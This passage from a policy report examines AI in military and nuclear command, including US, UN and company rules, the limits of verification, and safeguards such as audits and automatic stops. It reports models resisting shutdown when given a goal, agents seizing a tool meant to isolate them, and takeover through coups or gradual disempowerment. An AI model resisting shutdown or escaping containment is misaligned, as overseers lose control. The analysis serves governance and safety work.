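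The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it is to decide who should set such limits. The Pentagon objected that a supplier was trying to "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. A company that can veto military action has a great deal of power that no voter gave it. But a rule that AI must serve every lawful purpose protects nobody unless someone judges whether an order is lawful, as human soldiers can, at least in principle.

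A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* connects the danger of a coup with misalignment. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily have people keep it under control. A plotter might therefore hand the country to a system with aims of its own.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody plotted to take it and every system did what its owner wanted. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most police and military work, other states could also become less answerable to their citizens.

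Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Protest would matter less to a government that could predict and prevent it. Each step might be legal and even popular, so there might be no clear moment when someone broke the rules, as there is in a coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would struggle to resist because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers would use their wealth to influence the politicians who might protect those workers. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

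The argument is a forecast that largely depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose influence. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could slow the process. A pause would help only if people used it to rebuild their skills and institutions, since they would not automatically regain the work they had already handed over.

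### Sceptical replies

Armed forces care intensely about control, which is one reason to doubt all this. The Pentagon gave up a model that many of its staff preferred rather than accept the supplier's restrictions, so commanders are unlikely to keep a system that openly disobeys them. But the Pentagon was defending its freedom to use AI as it wished. That doesn't show it could do without AI or notice when AI is subtly wrong. The same desire for obedient systems also makes a coup easier.

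Nuclear organisations also change slowly. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that decades of safety work have made Cold War-style accidents and false alarms much less likely, and that leaders have very strong reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect people to keep control of launch decisions for years. They apply much less to hacking and propaganda, where AI agents are already in use, or to the ordinary intelligence software that feeds nuclear planning. *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (Reiner and Panda, 2026) discusses what happens when AI advances faster than a nuclear culture built on caution. An organisation that takes years to approve a system may also take years to approve its removal.

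The last reply is that a capable system need not have aims of its own. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes the narrower point that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not show that it has a motive to survive. If future systems remain tools that drop a task when told to, they are unlikely to resist correction deliberately. However, an assigned goal was enough to make some models resist shutdown. A tool with no aims would also still obey a plotter, and it would not keep its operators in practice.

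## Rules that limit delegation, and whether they can be checked

Nuclear-armed states have made their clearest promises about AI for the decision to launch, the step where they have least reason to use it. Their promises about using AI for warning and advice are much vaguer. Hardly any rules require a person to approve what an AI agent does in hacking or propaganda.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

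In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a narrower commitment to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers "informing" the president's decision, which includes warning assessments. But it still allows AI in those assessments, and it leaves each government to decide which actions are critical. Suppose software flags a missile launch, a language model summarises the evidence and drafts three options, and the president picks one four minutes later. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person made the decision. It would probably satisfy the 2022 promise too, as long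 as an officer read each of the AI's outputs before passing it on.

Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, but their votes at the United Nations give some indication of their views.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command systems. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, including the warning sensors. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. States would disclose how they put this into practice only voluntarily, and only as far as national security allows.

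The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

RSIS, a think tank in Singapore, summarises the reasons they gave:

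- **Russia** thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves.
- **France, Britain and the United States** objected that the text ignored what AI could do for nuclear command systems. China's reasoning was similar.
- **Pakistan** wanted the text to cover AI risks outside the command system as well, and complained that it overlooked how much states differ in running these systems and in what they disclose about them.

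The Western objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions possible benefits of AI only for disarmament and for reducing nuclear risks. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it takes note of their earlier promise and quotes it. One likely reason is that the resolution demands control over the whole system, while they had promised control only for actions they consider critical. RSIS suggests that they were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which even a resolution without legal force can create.

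RSIS is nevertheless hopeful, because the resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026 and gave states a place to keep talking. A parallel effort on military AI in general has a discouraging record. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States argued the 2025 text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. They reached no agreement, and Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding, according to Klare.

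### American law

The United States has put more in writing than any other nuclear-armed state, mostly through the annual defence act. Section 1638 of the act for 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ...". Read literally, this protects the steps that follow the president's decision, such as crews confirming an order and turning keys, but doesn't limit how AI may shape the decision itself.

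The same section supports using AI to improve planning and to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped write the provision, interprets it more broadly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes a policy that allows AI in early-warning capabilities while a human keeps the final authorisation. Under either interpretation, the section is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and creates no duty to report where the Pentagon has used AI.

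In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a stronger rule in its draft of the 2027 act. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

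Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left this out. The committee's ban would stop a machine from ordering a strike, which the Pentagon says it doesn't intend to allow. Gillibrand's bill would affect work that AI may well be doing soon, because somebody has to choose targets before a president can be given options.

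A targeting ban would be much harder to apply because, as Shanahan warned, the output of ordinary image software can end up being used in nuclear planning. A ban strict enough to exclude such software would also prevent it from catching a human mistake like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, while a looser ban would exclude almost nothing. Requiring a record of every use of AI that contributed to choosing a nuclear target, and requiring a person to confirm the target from the original images, might achieve more than either ban.

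The June ban was only a committee's proposal. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for robust limits in the bill. Negotiators released their agreed version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says this version is based on its own draft and the bill the House passed in July. Negotiators can drop or rewrite any provision, so the June draft does not show that the final text contains the ban.

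The table compares what each commitment covers.

| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | A human takes part in "critical" actions; AI allowed | Human control | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Political statement |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight; AI allowed | No decision initiated by a machine | Not binding |
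| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Welcomes some uses of AI | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | National policy without a penalty |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | No nuclear ban | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Proposal for a binding law |

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

For other weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the source of the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the phrase doesn't mean a person must control the weapon by hand. A commander can study the area, decide to send the weapon in and then let it pick its targets. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

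The directive's main protection is a review. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone uses it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an "urgent military need". Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reasons and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nobody has to notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

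A directive is also easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update this one within 90 days and to review it every year. The Senate committee's June draft would have written much of it into law and added detail. It required that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which investigators would need after a bad strike.

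### Weaker rules for hacking and propaganda

Directive 3000.09 requires two rounds of senior approval for a drone that selects its own targets. It expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it requires no such approval for an AI agent that could cut the power to a hospital.

Other rules still apply to the agent. In an armed conflict, the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects and attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. In peacetime, UN members have endorsed voluntary norms since 2015, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. American law also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, though an agent making two requests per second could make about 346,000 in that time. These rules cover an operation's effects or how it is reported, and none requires a person to approve an agent's next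 step.

A Senate bill on Pentagon AI contracts, S. 4656, published by govinfo, lists "unauthorized autonomous action", deceptive behaviour and greater ability to carry out cyber attacks among the model behaviours that should cause concern. The list describes the 2026 break-ins well, but it falls far short of a rule about which networks an agent may enter.

Rules on influence campaigns are weaker still. American law forbids covert action intended to influence politics or public opinion inside the United States, but it doesn't protect foreign audiences. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires labels on deepfakes, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. International law forbids coercing another state in its internal affairs, but governments disagree about when persuasion becomes coercion. The imagined agent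 that told soldiers' families to expect an attack on Friday might not have broken any clear rule.

### Limits set by companies

AI companies have been the most active enforcers against AI-run hacking and propaganda. They train models to refuse, watch for misuse and close accounts, and most of the documented campaigns came to light this way. These limits apply only to the companies' own customers. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned also ran other models on their own machines, which no company monitored.

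Unlike ordinary customers, a government that buys a model for its classified networks can negotiate the limits on how the model is used, or refuse them. Anthropic wanted two limits in its Pentagon contract, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The second would have ruled out a machine that launches missiles by itself. Neither would have covered software that assesses missile warnings or drafts nuclear options, cyber agents that do no lethal harm, or propaganda campaigns abroad. Even with both limits in the contract, most of the delegation described in this report could have gone ahead under human supervision.

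It lost, and the Pentagon moved the work to other suppliers. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to speed up the process of bringing in the most advanced models from several companies. He also called for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A company's limit does little to protect the public if the customer can find a rival without one, and the order should make that faster.

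There is still a good argument for company limits. Developers often know sooner than legislators how a model fails, and they can change their terms in a day. The Pentagon's leadership showed little patience for such concerns. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It would be better to replace a private veto with a public rule on the same subject, but until Congress passes one, a contract is one of the few places where anyone can write a limit down.

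### Why a rival cannot check

A state that keeps such a promise wants to know whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Arms control inspectors have mostly checked large objects. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they could visit missile bases and count the warheads on a missile. A silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the construction.

Software leaves no such trace, so a government could show inspectors one version of a warning program and run another, or remove an AI component before a visit and reinstall it an hour later.

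Cryptography solves a small part of the problem of checking compliance. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. An inspector could record the hash of an approved program and compare it with the hash of the installed copy on the next visit, without reading the program. A match would show that this copy hadn't changed, but not whether the computer was running it during an alert or what other computers were running.

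Suppose a command system has 200 components and a rival allows inspectors to examine 20, chosen at random. If one component contains forbidden AI, the inspectors have a 10% chance of examining it. If five do, the chance of examining at least one is about 41%. The chance of detecting the AI is lower if the inspectors might not recognise it or if someone might remove it before the inspection.

No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow even this much. RSIS describes them as consistently reluctant to disclose any details of their command systems, and they have a good reason. Anyone who knows how a warning program distinguishes a missile from a cloud also knows something about how to fool it, so showing inspectors that nuclear command is safe could make it less safe.

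Human control is just as hard to inspect. Inspectors could watch an officer approve every step of an exercise without learning whether that officer would have the time and independent information to refuse in a real alert.

Promises that nobody can check may still hold if breaking them brings no advantage. A state gains very little by handing the launch decision to AI, so the Biden–Xi statement is fairly believable without inspectors. States have a much stronger incentive to automate warning, targeting and cyber operations, and cheating in those areas would be almost impossible to detect. This probably helps explain why governments have promised so little about them.

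A state's own auditors have a much easier task, because they can get clearances, read the code and question the staff. A state also doesn't have to wait for its rivals before repairing its system, since a mistaken launch would be a disaster for it whatever they did. The most promising safeguards are therefore those a state can adopt alone.

### What each safeguard would catch

The table tests five proposals against faults described in earlier sections.

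| Safeguard | A fault it could have caught | What it would miss | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Test software that could reach NORAD's live display in 1979 | Changes made after the review | Only that a review took place |
| Incident reporting | Knight Capital's weak controls, after the loss in 2011 | Faults that nobody notices or admits | No, unless the state shares its reports |
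| Independent audit | An adviser that recommends a launch in English and not in Japanese | Conditions that no test can reproduce | No |
| Automatic stop | A cyber agent that starts using a control computer | People who escalate because of false information | Hardly |
| Longer decision time | The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 | Errors that last longer than the delay | Partly |

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of everything that could lead to an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind of review that accounts for AI. It argues that older reviews relied on two assumptions that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, and that engineers can test them adequately. It also points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand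 nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a review would need both groups.

Such a review could find the systems that nobody regards as nuclear, if the reviewers had the authority to trace intelligence back to its source. But its findings would quickly go out of date. If reviewers came every five years and a supplier updated its model every month, about 60 updates would enter service between visits. Reviews would therefore have to take place after any major change, as well as on a regular schedule.

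Incident reporting covers the time between reviews. The Senate committee's June draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous and AI systems. The House Armed Services Committee included its own reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Records of near misses are valuable because nuclear accidents are too rare to learn from. If a cyber unit found that its agent had accidentally entered a neutral country's network, warning other units might prevent the next intrusion.

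But people must notice an incident before they can report it, and in one case Anthropic took seven months to notice. Officers also have to believe that a report won't end their careers. A record that covers only the Pentagon's own systems would miss faults that a supplier had already seen with another customer. Secrecy would also keep many reports on nuclear systems from reaching the engineers who could fix them.

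Independent audits look for faults before they cause an incident. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues observe that companies release new frontier models many times in that time. The act also counts a system as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A program that advises a few dozen officers on nuclear options could be among the most dangerous in the department and still not qualify.

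The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for testing systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. That is the right standard, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. An audit is also less reliable if the system tested differs from the one in service. An auditor who tests the model without its military instructions, documents and tools may miss a sentence in the instructions or documents that changes the model's advice.

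An automatic stop blocks a machine's action until a person releases it. It suits cyber operations best, because a second program can check each action against a list of permitted systems and halt the agent the first time it targets a system not on the list. The stop has to be outside the agent's control, since OpenAI's agents took over a tool meant to isolate them.

In nuclear forces, a stop creates a new danger, because an enemy who could trigger it might disarm the state just before an attack. The stop should therefore block only automated actions and leave people able to send orders by another route. Even then, it can't prevent people from escalating. In the imagined crisis between X and Y, a stop might have kept the agent from restarting the satellite's control computer, but after the restart, leaders moved the missiles and raised the alert themselves.

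Longer decision times are the only proposal in the table that doesn't depend on anyone finding the fault. The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 were all over within about half an hour, so a government that could wait an hour would have seen each one end before it had to decide. The hour would also give leaders time to ask whether a rival's agent had entered a network by mistake. It would help less against a forged message or a persuasive but wrong assessment that everyone still believed when the hour was up.

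A state that delays its launch may lose its silos, so it needs submarines or other weapons that can survive a first strike. For some states these are expensive or unobtainable. A government could also promise to wait and then launch early, and no inspector could check what a president intends.

Physical delays, such as storing warheads some hours away from their missiles, are easier to check. Inspectors who could count the warheads on a missile could also confirm that it had none and that the warheads were in storage. The main objection is that in a crisis each side might rush to put the warheads back. Satellites would detect the lorries, and the other side might take the movement for preparation for an attack. A state could reduce this danger by keeping its submarines armed while it took the warheads off its land-based missiles, because it would then have no urgent need to put them back.
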